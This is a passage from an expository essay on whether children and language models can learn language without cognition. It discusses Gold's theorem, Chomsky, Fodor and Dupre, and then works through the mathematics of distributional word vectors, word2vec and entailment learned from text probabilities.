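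1. Repeat "old" until the learner guesses Language 0. It must do so eventually, because someone learning Language 0 would never hear anything else.
2. Introduce "very old", and repeat both phrases until the learner guesses Language 1, as it must for the same reason.
3. Introduce "very very old", wait for Language 2, and continue in this way for ever.

The teacher eventually presents every phrase of the unlimited language, so the learner should settle on that language. But it changes its guess infinitely often. So no learner can identify every language on the list. A learner that always guessed the unlimited language would be right about English, but if the target were Language 1, it would never hear a phrase that revealed its mistake.

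The difficulty disappears if someone also tells the learner which strings are not sentences. Gold proved that this information is enough for a very large class of languages, which Pinker takes to include all human ones. He reports that parents rarely correct their children's grammar and that children take little notice when they do. Lappin, in *Machine Learning and the Cognitive Basis of Natural Language*, cites later case studies by Chouinard and Clark in which parents supplied a good deal of correction. If Pinker is right, Gold's theorem supports an argument about children:

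1. Children learn from sentences, without reliable information about what is not a sentence.
2. From sentences alone, no learner can identify every language in a broad class.
3. Children do learn the language spoken around them.
4. So children consider only a restricted class of languages.

Pinker says that anyone who accepts this conclusion must also accept at least a weak form of nativism, the view that children are born with expectations about what languages are like.

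Most replies reject the assumption that the teacher is malicious. If speakers produce their sentences with fairly stable probabilities, the absence of a sentence is evidence that the language excludes it. Suppose a quarter of phrases in the unlimited language contain two or more "very"s. The chance of hearing twenty phrases with at most one "very" each is then three quarters to the power of twenty, or about 0.3 per cent. If Language 1 uses "old" and "very old" in the same proportion as the unlimited language does, twenty such phrases favour Language 1 by about 315 to one. In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner reasoning this way can converge on the right grammar from sentences alone, given a prior estimate of how likely each grammar is.

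A learner has to weigh a grammar's simplicity against how probable the grammar makes the sentences the learner has heard. Simplicity alone would not be enough because, as Pinker points out, a grammar that allows every possible string of words is fairly simple and will never conflict with anything a learner hears. But such a grammar gives the heard sentences a low probability, because it spreads its probability over so much nonsense.

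Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a learner that weighs the two in this way. It constructs small computer programs from operations that are not specific to language, such as joining two lists, comparing two strings, tossing a coin and calling a program from within itself. Given only positive examples, it searches for short programs that make those examples probable. They tested it on 56 artificial languages. One contains "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on, a rough model of nested pairs such as "if" and "then". For this language, the learner found a program that puts an "a" in front and a "b" behind, and two times out of three inserts another copy of the whole pattern between them. It also learned languages that require more powerful grammars, though it only approximated one based on Chinese numerals.

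These results count against the idea that Gold's theorem proves learners need inborn knowledge of grammar. They give less support to the view that acquisition can do without cognition, because Yang and Piantadosi present their operations as general cognitive tools, part of a language of thought that people also use in arithmetic and cooking. The strings in their experiments also have no meanings, so the learner acquired only form.

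A learner also has limited time. Pinker calculates that a learner trying every grammar of a simple kind, with seven words and seven internal states, would have to test more than 10^100 of them. Chater and Vitányi proved that an idealised learner can acquire any computable language from positive examples, but that learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out. Discussing this result, Kodner and colleagues say that every known method that covers all computable languages needs an infeasible amount of time and data, so a real learner must search a smaller space. That seems right, and it strengthens the case for inductive bias, but it doesn't show that the bias has to be cognitive.

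### Chomsky's review of Skinner

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech in the terms he had used for rats and pigeons. He argued that what people say depends on the stimuli around them and on which of their past responses brought rewards. Noam Chomsky's 1959 review attacked both claims. In one of his examples, a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting controlled this response. But the person might have said that the painting was hanging too low or that it clashed with the wallpaper, and Skinner would then have had to name other properties. He could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so naming the stimulus did not explain why the person gave that response.

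Chomsky's broader argument was roughly this:

1. What an organism learns depends on its experience and also on how it processes that experience.
2. Organisms that process the same experience differently will learn different things.
3. So a theory that mentions only experience and behaviour cannot explain learning.

In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, networks with different designs learned different rules from the same examples, so explaining why a transformer learned the hierarchical rule requires describing the transformer. But that description could consist of its layers, its connections and the rule for changing its weights. The argument therefore refutes theories that ignore the learner's internal structure, as Skinner's nearly did, without showing that the learner must have thoughts.

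Chomsky later made the stronger claim that children know things about their language that their experience could not have taught them. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus. His best-known example is about forming questions. To turn "The man is tall" into a question, English speakers move "is" to the front. In "The man who is tall is in the room", they move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only short questions might move the first "is" instead and ask "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Dupre says that researchers never observe this mistake. Chomsky concluded that children assume from the start that rules depend on structure.

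Lappin calls this a "What else could it be?" argument, which anyone can challenge by finding an alternative. In 2005 Reali and Christiansen seemed to have found one, a program that favoured the correct questions using only statistics about pairs of neighbouring words. Kam and colleagues later found that the program's performance collapsed without the accidental clue provided by the pairs "who is" and "that is", which are common in English for unrelated reasons, as in "Who is that?"

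In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that Ahuja and colleagues have since used the same data with a more realistic training objective and obtained the rule based on sentence structure. If so, the learner needs some combination of design and objective that favours rules based on structure, but it does not need an explicit assumption that rules take that form.

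One case in Dupre's survey concerns meaning. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that he ordered neither. The word-for-word equivalent in Mandarin means only that he left out at least one of them. Young children learning Mandarin nevertheless understand it in the English way, and researchers have found the same in Japanese, Russian and Turkish. The children can't have copied this from their parents. Starting with the narrower meaning is safe because a child will discover her mistake when an adult uses the sentence about someone who ordered the pasta. A child learning English who started with the wider meaning would, like Gold's learner, never hear anything that contradicted it.

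Dupre takes this as strong evidence for an inborn bias that, at least initially, seems specific to language. A learner that weighs probabilities would also lean towards the narrower meaning until it heard a counterexample, so the bias may be more general. In a study of a related construction, children learning Korean did not reliably choose the narrower meaning and seemed to pick one at random.

### Fodor's regress

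Fodor's argument, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), demands much more of the learner. It can be put like this:

1. To learn a word is to form a hypothesis about what it means and test the hypothesis against evidence.
2. Nobody can form a hypothesis without being able to represent what it is about.
3. The correct hypothesis about "kettle" is that it applies to kettles.
4. So anyone who learns the word "kettle" could already represent kettles.

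If the learner represents kettles in a language she has learned, the same argument applies to the words of that language, and so on without end. Fodor stopped the regress by proposing a language of thought that nobody learns. His proposal would be less surprising if people built most concepts out of a few simple ones, as they might build "bachelor" out of "unmarried" and "man". But in 1981 Fodor argued that very few words have such definitions, which leaves an enormous number of concepts that no one can have learned.

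The developmental psychologist Susan Carey tried to show how children could acquire a new concept without already having it. Dupre (2022), in *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind*, summarises her account of number words. Children first memorise "one, two, three, four, five" as they would a nonsense rhyme. They can also see at a glance whether there are one, two or three things, and they gradually connect the first few words to what they see. For a while a child may hand over one toy when asked for one, but grab at random when asked for a larger number. Once children have learned the meanings of the words up to about "four", they suddenly understand the rest of the list. Carey proposes that they notice a parallel between moving to the next word in the list and adding one more object. A defender of Fodor could reply that nobody can notice this parallel without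 being able to represent "one more", so Carey may still have to explain where that concept comes from.

Language models may be a counterexample to the claim that learning is always hypothesis testing. Gradient descent doesn't involve stating what "kettle" means and checking whether the statement is true. Yet the internal states that the word produces in a model are random before training, and after training they differ systematically from those that "kennel" produces. If these states represent anything, the model has gained a new way to represent something.

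Fodor could answer in at least two ways. He could class gradient descent with purely physical causes, such as a blow on the head, which he allowed might give someone a new concept but did not count as learning. Gradient descent fits poorly there, because the changes it makes depend on the evidence and tend to improve the model's predictions. He could also say that the untrained network was already capable of every state it later reached. That is true, but a network can be capable of reaching a state without already containing it, just as a blank sheet of paper can hold any sentence before one is written on it.

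Whether children learn in anything like this way is a separate question. *LLMs and Human Cognition*, a blog post, recalls that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not learn language because their representations lacked the right structure. Chomsky now objects that language models learn too much, including systems of symbols that no human could acquire. According to the post, both objections assume that human learners construct theories and test them. Given the performance of language models, the post questions how much of language processing works that way. *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that current AI systems use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation. So gradient descent is a counterexample to Fodor's premise as a claim about every possible learner, but it does not refute the premise as a claim about children.

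### Structure that learners impose

The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that the rules and symbols of language exist in public, in speech and writing, and that a brain which only recognises patterns can learn to use them without containing any rules itself. Dupre argues that this gets the direction wrong:

1. The categories that grammatical rules refer to have no reliable mark in what a learner hears.
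2. To learn such a rule from speech, a learner must be able to tell which words belong to the category.
3. So the learner supplies the categories and imposes them on speech.

Dupre's examples include the difference between auxiliary verbs and ordinary ones. The word "have" sounds the same in "I have not eaten" and "I have three siblings", but speakers of most varieties of English now reject "I have not three siblings". Dupre also applies the argument to learning by prediction. He says that learners cannot tell whether their predictions about speech were correct until they have recognised what they heard as a verb, an auxiliary and so on.

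That does not hold for a language model, because its training procedure can check a prediction without a definition of a verb. A category also doesn't have to be marked in the sound of a single word, because the surrounding words can indicate it. "Have" occurs in noticeably different contexts before "eaten" than before "three", and a model that tracks these contexts makes better predictions. Futrell and Mahowald compare the belief that a system trained on strings can represent only strings to the belief that people can represent only sounds because they learn language by listening.

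Dupre's stronger evidence is that children say things nobody around them says. Thornton and Crain found that a third of the English-speaking children they tested produced questions such as "Who do you think who is in the box?" English-speaking adults do not ask questions this way, but the structure is correct in German. The children were therefore not copying a pattern, and a random mistake would be unlikely to match the grammar of another language. Something in the way they process speech led them to this structure, but the finding does not establish whether it was a set of symbols and rules, as Dupre believes, or a bias that a network could have.

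A version of his point also applies to how language models get their data. Dupre quotes the linguist Howard Lasnik, who says that the big step in learning a language is from "noise" to "word". A text-only model never takes that step, because the people who wrote its training text had already divided speech into words, spelled each word consistently, and marked where sentences end. Such a model's success therefore does not show how much of that structure a learner could find in raw sound.

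### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what they present as a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like cognition by training a system on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and every learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, below a certain size, that satisfies

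Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n symbols to describe, B(s) is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of doing something human-like by accident. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time. The argument is:

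1. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow astronomically with its size. The solver sees pairs of a string and a single bit, and knows that either some small program predicts the bit perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. It has to say which.
2. If Dr. Ingenia had a feasible learning method, the solver could use it. It would give the method the pairs, run it several times and test the resulting programs on new pairs. If one did better than guessing, a perfect program must exist.
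3. So Dr. Ingenia has no feasible learning method.
4. The same applies to substantial parts of cognition, including language.

In a reply to this proof, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the meaning of "the data" changes partway through. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the data as examples of human behaviour, but the solver gives Dr. Ingenia's method whatever pairs come with the problem, and these need not resemble anything a person would do. The proof works only if her method must handle every source of data that a computer could feasibly sample from. It therefore shows that no feasible method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

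Guerzhoy adds that one could replace "human behaviour" with "labelled photographs" and the proof would still work. It would show that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, or even to separate bright pictures from dark ones. Programs have classified ImageNet pictures since 2012. These tasks are feasible because the data have structure and the learner has an inductive bias that suits that structure. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure too. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the structure of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is not enough to make learning feasible.

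The reply seems decisive. Children also seem to be a counterexample to the broad reading of the theorem, since they learn to talk much like the people around them within a few years. They can do this because they only have to learn human languages. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like cognition, and the failure of the theorem's proof is not evidence that they can.

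### Language models as theories

Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea that building a system with cognition is enough to explain cognition, and this objection does not depend on their theorem. In 2023 Piantadosi, one of the designers of the general-purpose learner, argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that language models are themselves theories of language. He reasoned that they are precise enough to run on a computer, make predictions about any sentence, and can be compared with rival theories. He also argued that they succeed with a relatively unconstrained design, so children may not need inborn knowledge of grammar.

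Kodner and colleagues reply that language models do not answer the central question of how children learn language from so little data. A child hears at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which a child would take 30,000 years to hear at that rate. Kodner and colleagues compare using language models to explain human language to using aeroplanes to explain how birds fly. They add that a scientific theory has to provide an explanation people can understand as well as correct predictions. Even judging whether a model has matched human ability requires a separate account of that ability, which linguistics supplies.

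*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) raises another objection to the claim about design. Over many years, companies and universities have tried a vast number of models, kept those that did best on language tests, and modified them further, a process the paper compares to natural selection. A design chosen because it learns language well is poor evidence about whether a learner needs special preparation for language. The paper also quotes Piantadosi himself as saying that every model has "certain tendencies and biases", so the dispute is about how specific those biases are.

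Portelance and Jasbi (2024), in *On the goals of linguistic theory*, make the question more precise by separating the trained model from the untrained one. A trained model resembles a grammar of one language, while the untrained design and the training objective together resemble a theory of how a learner gets from data to a grammar. They then apply three standards that Chomsky proposed in the 1960s, illustrating them with an eighteenth-century mechanical duck that ate food and appeared to digest it. A model is observationally adequate if it behaves like a duck, descriptively adequate if it also works like one inside, and explanatorily adequate if it develops like one as well. Current language models do well on behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine how closely their internal workings resemble ours, but their development plainly differs from a child's.

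Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald tried to find a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), and in April 2026 they answered 25 commentaries on it. They say that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and that linguists still have the best account of what speakers know. In their view, language models are useful to linguists as model systems that can suggest how a brain might learn and represent grammar. Some linguists doubt that the position is as moderate as it sounds, including Rawski and Heinz, who joked that the formal linguist in the article was invited to dinner as the main course.

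Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models useless for linguistics. They say the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas human language comes from a system in the mind that generates hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that even if all of this were true, it would not support the conclusion. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the simple statistical models of the time could not tell "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because neither string had occurred in their data. But a system can learn from strings, give them probabilities and still represent hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which researchers found such structure inside language models and changed the models' output by altering it. They also concede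 that the structures are sometimes wrong, and that models do not always generalise as people seem to.

Kodner and colleagues are right about children, but their argument does not show that the models explain nothing. If a transformer can learn some piece of grammar without a particular bias or kind of data, there is one less reason to think children must have it. A better theory of how children learn language would still have to account for how much they hear, the mistakes they make while learning, and how they use other people's gaze and intentions.

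### Which kinds of "without cognition" are left

Most of these arguments are compatible with *blank start*, the one of the three readings of "without cognition" that claims a learner begins with no concepts or mental abilities. Goodman's puzzle, Gold's theorem and Chomsky's review show that a learner needs an inductive bias, but not that the bias must be a concept. Fodor's argument would rule out *blank start* altogether, and Dupre's would rule it out for the categories of grammar, but both depend on claims about learning that do not hold for gradient descent.

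*Mindless training*, the claim that the learning procedure is not itself cognitive, conflicts only with Fodor's view that all learning is hypothesis testing. Fodor may be right about children, or about some of what they do, but language models don't support his view as a general law.

*Mindless result*, the claim that the finished system has no cognitive processes, is harder to defend. Dupre holds that knowing a language consists in applying rules to internal symbols. If he is right, any system that really acquired a language would have to do something of the kind, and so would have cognitive processes, however mindless its training was. His argument then gives no reason to deny that a network could learn a language. The intractability theorem rules out none of the three readings, because it is not specifically about human language.

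## How word meanings are learned from patterns of use

The simplest programs that learn about word meaning work only by counting. They have an inductive bias, because people choose what they count and how they compare the results, but they start with no concepts and do not infer what a speaker has in mind. Their counts can still show that "coffee" is more like "tea" than like "truck". This is closest to meaning as inferential role, but it is cruder, because a measure of how alike two words are does not specify what follows from a sentence that contains them.

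### The distributional hypothesis

These programs rely on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) argued for it by comparing "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". English speakers might well use "oculist" or "eye-doctor" to complete "I've had my eyes examined by the same ___ for twenty years", but hardly anyone would use "lawyer". Harris added that the sentence with "lawyer" might even be true of somebody, but his comparison depends on how often people say such things. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" share nearly all their contexts, apart from sentences that contain both, such as an explanation that one is a fancier name for the other. He concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

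In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the sentence that textbooks usually quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was "ass", which appears in phrases such as "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". He also pointed out that people write about milking cows but not tigresses, which distinguishes the word "cow" from "tigress".

Both linguists were cautious about how much this explains. Harris did not think that listing a word's contexts could fully define it, and Firth called a word's usual company only one of its meanings. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) quotes a counterexample from an earlier book by Harris, in which "bumped into a pole" could describe either a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland.

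The hypothesis is plausible mainly because people write about things. They pour, spill and sweeten both coffee and tea, so they write similar sentences about them. Counts of neighbouring words therefore indirectly record what people do with the things they name, even though the counting program has no access to those things.

### From counts to vectors

Suppose a program pairs each word in a small collection of text with every word up to four places to its left or right. Each neighbour is called a context. This produces 1,000 word-context pairs. "Coffee" is the word in 50 of them, "drink" is the context in 40, and 20 have both.

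Raw counts are misleading, because words like "the" occur near everything. The program therefore compares each count with what chance would produce, using a measure called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the proportion of pairs that combine word w with context c, while p(w) and p(c) are the proportions that contain w and c respectively. For "coffee" and "drink", the ratio is 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.04) = 10. The two occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. If "the" is the context in 200 pairs and "coffee" is the word in ten of them, the PMI is zero, because chance alone would produce ten.

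Let the context "drive" also occur in 40 pairs, and add the words "tea" and "truck":

| Word | All pairs | With "drink" | With "drive" | PMI with "drink" | PMI with "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 50 | 20 | 4 | 3.3 | 1 |
| tea | 25 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| truck | 25 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns give each word a vector, which is just a list of numbers. "Coffee" is (3.3, 1), "tea" is (3, 0) and "truck" is (0, 4). One can draw these as arrows on graph paper and compare words by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle:

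cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Coffee" and "tea" score 0.96, "coffee" and "truck" 0.29, and "tea" and "truck" 0. The program would get the same answer if "coffee" and "tea" never appeared in the same sentence, because it compares the words that appear near each of them.

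Real vectors of this kind have a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero. But even a few columns can separate words clearly. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use raw counts from Wikipedia for three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer". The cosine between the vectors for "digital" and "information" is 0.996, while the cosine between those for "cherry" and "information" is 0.018.

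The size of the window also affects which words end up close together. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, are fictional schools from other stories, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", characters in the same books. A narrow window groups words that could replace each other, and a wide one groups words that belong to the same topic. The text is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the learner's inductive bias.

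### Word2vec and the table it never builds

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, then at Google, released word2vec, which learns much shorter vectors by making predictions. It gives every word two vectors of perhaps a few hundred random numbers, one for when it is the word and one for when it is the context. When it meets "apricot jam" in the text, it adjusts the numbers to raise the dot product of "apricot" and "jam". It also pairs "apricot" with words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy", and lowers those dot products. In effect, it learns to tell real pairs from fake ones, using the formula

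P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

PMI appears nowhere in this procedure. But Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best possible dot products are PMI values, give or take a constant. The small collection above shows why. It contains 20 real pairs of "coffee" with "drink". If the program draws one fake pair for each real one, it will produce this combination about twice by accident, since 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2. The odds that such a pair is real are therefore ten to one, and the formula gives those odds when the dot product is the logarithm of ten. That is the PMI again, in natural logarithms instead of base two. If the program draws k fake pairs for every real one, the odds fall by a factor of k:

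w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

If one table holds all the word vectors and another holds all the context vectors, multiplying the two gives the complete table of PMI values, shifted by log k. Finding two tables whose product is a given table is called factorisation, and word2vec does this implicitly, without building the large table.

The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every entry in the table. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table would have about 36 billion entries, and short vectors can only approximate it. In the full table, "car" and "automobile" are separate columns, so a word that often occurs near one may not look similar to a word that often occurs near the other. Compression may help here, because short vectors cannot keep all such columns separate.

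Levy and Goldberg also compared word2vec with methods that start from the counts, training all of them on Wikipedia. On one set of human ratings of word similarity, the two approaches did about equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for the best count-based method and 0.67 for the best version of word2vec. But on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got 63 per cent right and the best count-based method 47 per cent. They suspect this is because word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs. The factorisation result therefore explains what word2vec is trained to approximate, but does not fully explain how well its vectors work.

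### Categories and analogies

Word vectors also fall into categories and subcategories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains this using WordNet, a database in which people have filed words under broader ones, such as "spaniel" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The farther apart two words are in WordNet, the less they tend to occur together, on average. The paper derives the arrangement of the vectors from this pattern, with longer vectors adding finer distinctions. The derivation ignores how individual words depart from the average, so it explains the general layout better than the position of any one word.

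The best-known result from the word2vec period is that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Programs had already solved analogies from word statistics before that. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) credits Peter Turney with using vectors to solve them in 2004.

The arithmetic works because PMI is a logarithm. Suppose that being royal makes "throne" fifty times more likely to appear near a word, for men and women alike, and that being female makes "she" ten times more likely, for royals and commoners alike. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each attribute adds a fixed amount to the vector. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves the amount that royalty adds, and adding this to "woman" gives "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives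 this result for an idealised language in which every word is a list of yes-or-no attributes. Real words fit this description less well, since a queen can also be a bee or a chess piece. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, the best method solved just under two thirds of a set of analogies that included capital cities and grammar.

### Opposites and rare words

Simple word vectors are bad at distinguishing opposites from synonyms. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "drink", so the cosine between their vectors is high, as it is for synonyms. The text does contain evidence of the difference, since people blow on soup because it is hot and seldom because it is cold. But such contexts are few compared with those the two words share, so they have little effect on the vectors.

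Some of the missing information is in word order, which these programs ignore within the window. Harris had noticed that "buy" and "sell" occur in similar sentences with the people swapped. If Ann buys a car from Bob, Bob sells a car to Ann. The programs therefore count almost the same words around both verbs. Language models do use order, and current ones rarely confuse buyers with sellers or hot with cold in ordinary sentences.

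PMI exaggerates coincidences involving rare words. If "quokka" occurs in only one of the 1,000 pairs, and its context "Tuesday" also occurs only in that pair, their PMI is log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. This single coincidence looks three times as strong as the link between "coffee" and "drink". Later programs reduced the problem by building words out of parts. One called fastText represents "where" as the sum of vectors for the whole word and for fragments such as "whe" and "her", so it can make a guess about a word that was not in its training data. Modern language models also split rare words into pieces, and they can often use an unfamiliar word correctly when the prompt includes a definition or a few examples, without any change to their weights.

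### A vector for each occurrence

Word2vec gives "mouse" one vector, which covers both the animal and the computer device. A language model also starts with one fixed vector for each token, but its layers then mix in information from the surrounding text. Its vector for "mouse" in "the cat chased the mouse" therefore ends up different from its vector in "she plugged in the mouse". Models such as BERT, which fills in blanks, made this approach standard from 2018, and today's chatbots all use it.

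These vectors still come from predicting words in context, but the context is now all the preceding text instead of a single neighbour. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends Levy and Goldberg's factorisation to this case. The large table now pairs whole passages with the tokens that can follow them, and concepts correspond to the main directions in which its entries vary. The analysis greatly simplifies the network, so it describes what the training objective favours more than what a particular transformer does.

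Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, uses "Jordan" to show how context separates a word's senses. After "travelled to", many place names could replace "Jordan", but few other names could. A model's vector for that position reflects all the words that could plausibly appear there, so it represents this Jordan as a country rather than a basketball player.

### A theorem about accurate prediction

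Wang also proved that a model that predicts tokens accurately must place their fixed vectors according to the contexts in which the tokens occur. The theorem measures the difference between two tokens' contexts by the Hellinger distance, H. It is 0 if the tokens occur in exactly the same contexts with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never share a context. Let d be the distance between the tokens' vectors, ε the model's average prediction error, and p the frequency of the rarer token. Then

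H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²d²/8)) + √(ε/p)

H ≥ √(1 − exp(−b²d²/8)) − √(ε/p)

The constants b and B depend on how much the model's context vectors vary. The theorem requires the context vectors to vary in every direction in which the token vectors differ, since otherwise two tokens' vectors could differ in ways that never affect a prediction. It also assumes that the model scores each token by a dot product, as word2vec does, and converts the scores into probabilities in the standard way.

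If prediction is perfect, ε is zero and the last term disappears. Two tokens then have the same vector exactly when they have the same distribution of contexts, and tokens with very different contexts must have vectors that are far apart. This is the distributional hypothesis with "similar meanings" replaced by "nearby vectors", and training a model to predict tokens is enough to produce this relationship.

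When prediction is imperfect, the guarantee weakens quickly for rare words. If ε is 0.0001 and a token makes up 1% of the text, the last term is 0.1. If the token makes up 0.01%, the term is 1, and the theorem rules nothing out because H cannot be larger than 1. A word like "kettle" may make up only about one token in a million, so the error would have to be below one millionth for the theorem to rule anything out, and real models' errors are almost certainly much larger. The bound is so loose partly because it allows for all of a model's error to fall on a single token.

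Wang's simulation suggests that learning by prediction can work better than the theorem guarantees. It used an artificial language of 48 words, arranged in 16 groups of three synonyms. Small transformers learned to predict the next word from 500,000 examples, with no information about the groups. In one of them, the distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences between their contexts. The theorem did not guarantee this result, because even the lowest error of any design, 0.074, makes the theorem's last term about 1.9 for a word of average frequency. Wang leaves tests on large language models to future work.

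Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make almost identical predictions and still arrange their internal vectors very differently. Their proof uses models that are nearly certain of every answer, and they found something similar in networks that classify photographs. Text can usually continue in several ways, so the problem may be less serious for language models, but accurate prediction alone does not guarantee a particular arrangement of vectors.

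### Relations without objects

If meaning consists of relations among words, these vectors may already contain a lot of it. Sahlgren (2008) argues in *The distributional hypothesis* that they are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. That conclusion depends on leaving reference out of linguistic meaning.

If someone replaced every word in the collection with an arbitrary number, so that "coffee" became 17 and "drink" became 42, all the counts would stay the same. The PMI of 17 and 42 would still be 3.3 bits, and the vector for 17 would still be close to the vector for whatever number replaced "tea". A text-only language model is in this position because it receives its tokens as numbers. Its vectors record how 17 is related to other numbers, but not that 17 is the name of a drink made from roasted beans. This leaves open whether the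 pattern of relations resembles the way people perceive things closely enough to help identify them.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate learning from context with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. It appears in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, where "spinach" or "chard" might also appear, so a reader can guess that it is a leafy green vegetable. The guess is right, since ongchoi is water spinach. But the reader already knows how spinach looks and tastes, while a program that has only word counts places "ongchoi" near "spinach" with no information about what either of them is.

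Firth's idea of context was broader than the one these programs use. Brunila and LaViolette point out that Harris kept his analysis within language, whereas Firth began with the "context of situation", which included the people talking, what they were doing, the objects around them and the effect of their words. A word's context would therefore include the cup on the table, which a text-only model has no access to.

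## How text can reveal which sentences follow from others

Word vectors do not capture entailment, the relation that holds between two sentences when the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way around. A learner that knew which sentences entail which others would know a large part of their inferential roles.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that the probabilities of texts can reveal entailment, provided that the writers follow certain patterns. The learner needs no information about which sentences are true or what they are about. This is the strongest positive result so far about learning meaning from text alone. Merrill had earlier helped prove that assertions are not enough to teach some kinds of language. The later proof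 reaches a positive result by assuming more about the writers.

### Authors who write only what they believe

In the simplest version, an author believes that the world is a certain way and writes one sentence after another. She picks each one at random, with equal probability, from all the sentences she believes are true, regardless of what she has already written. She stops when she picks an end marker, which counts as a sentence that is always true.

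Suppose that a third of authors have no cats, a third have one and a third have two, and that the language has only three sentences and the end marker:

| The author has | Sentences she can write | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| no cats | "no cats", end marker | 1/2 |
| one cat | "at least one", end marker | 1/2 |
| two cats | "at least one", "at least two", end marker | 1/3 |

Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Only an author with two cats can write "at least two" followed by "at least one", so that text has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The text that repeats "at least two" also has probability 1/27, for the same reason.

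In the other direction, "at least one" followed by "at least two" again has probability 1/27, or 4/108. But authors with one cat can also write "at least one" twice. They add 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 to the probability of that repetition, which brings it to 13/108, so the two values differ.

The theorem is that x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). To see why, let p(w) be the share of authors who believe they are in situation w, and n(w) the number of sentences true in w. Then p(xx) is the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over all the situations in which x is true. To get p(xy), one adds up the same quantities, but only for situations in which y is true as well. So

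p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w)/n(w)², over the situations where x is true and y is false

Every term in this sum is positive, so the difference can be zero only if there are no such situations, which is the definition of entailment. In the example, the difference is 9/108, or 1/12, and all of it comes from authors with one cat.

The calculation uses only the sentences' probabilities, so, as with word counts, replacing the sentences with arbitrary numbers would not change the result. A learner could discover that sentence 31 entails sentence 12 without knowing what the situations are, or even how many there are. But it could not discover that sentence 31 is about cats, because sentences about having at least one or two debts could produce exactly the same probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to meaning as inferential role, not to reference.

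### Authors who avoid saying the obvious

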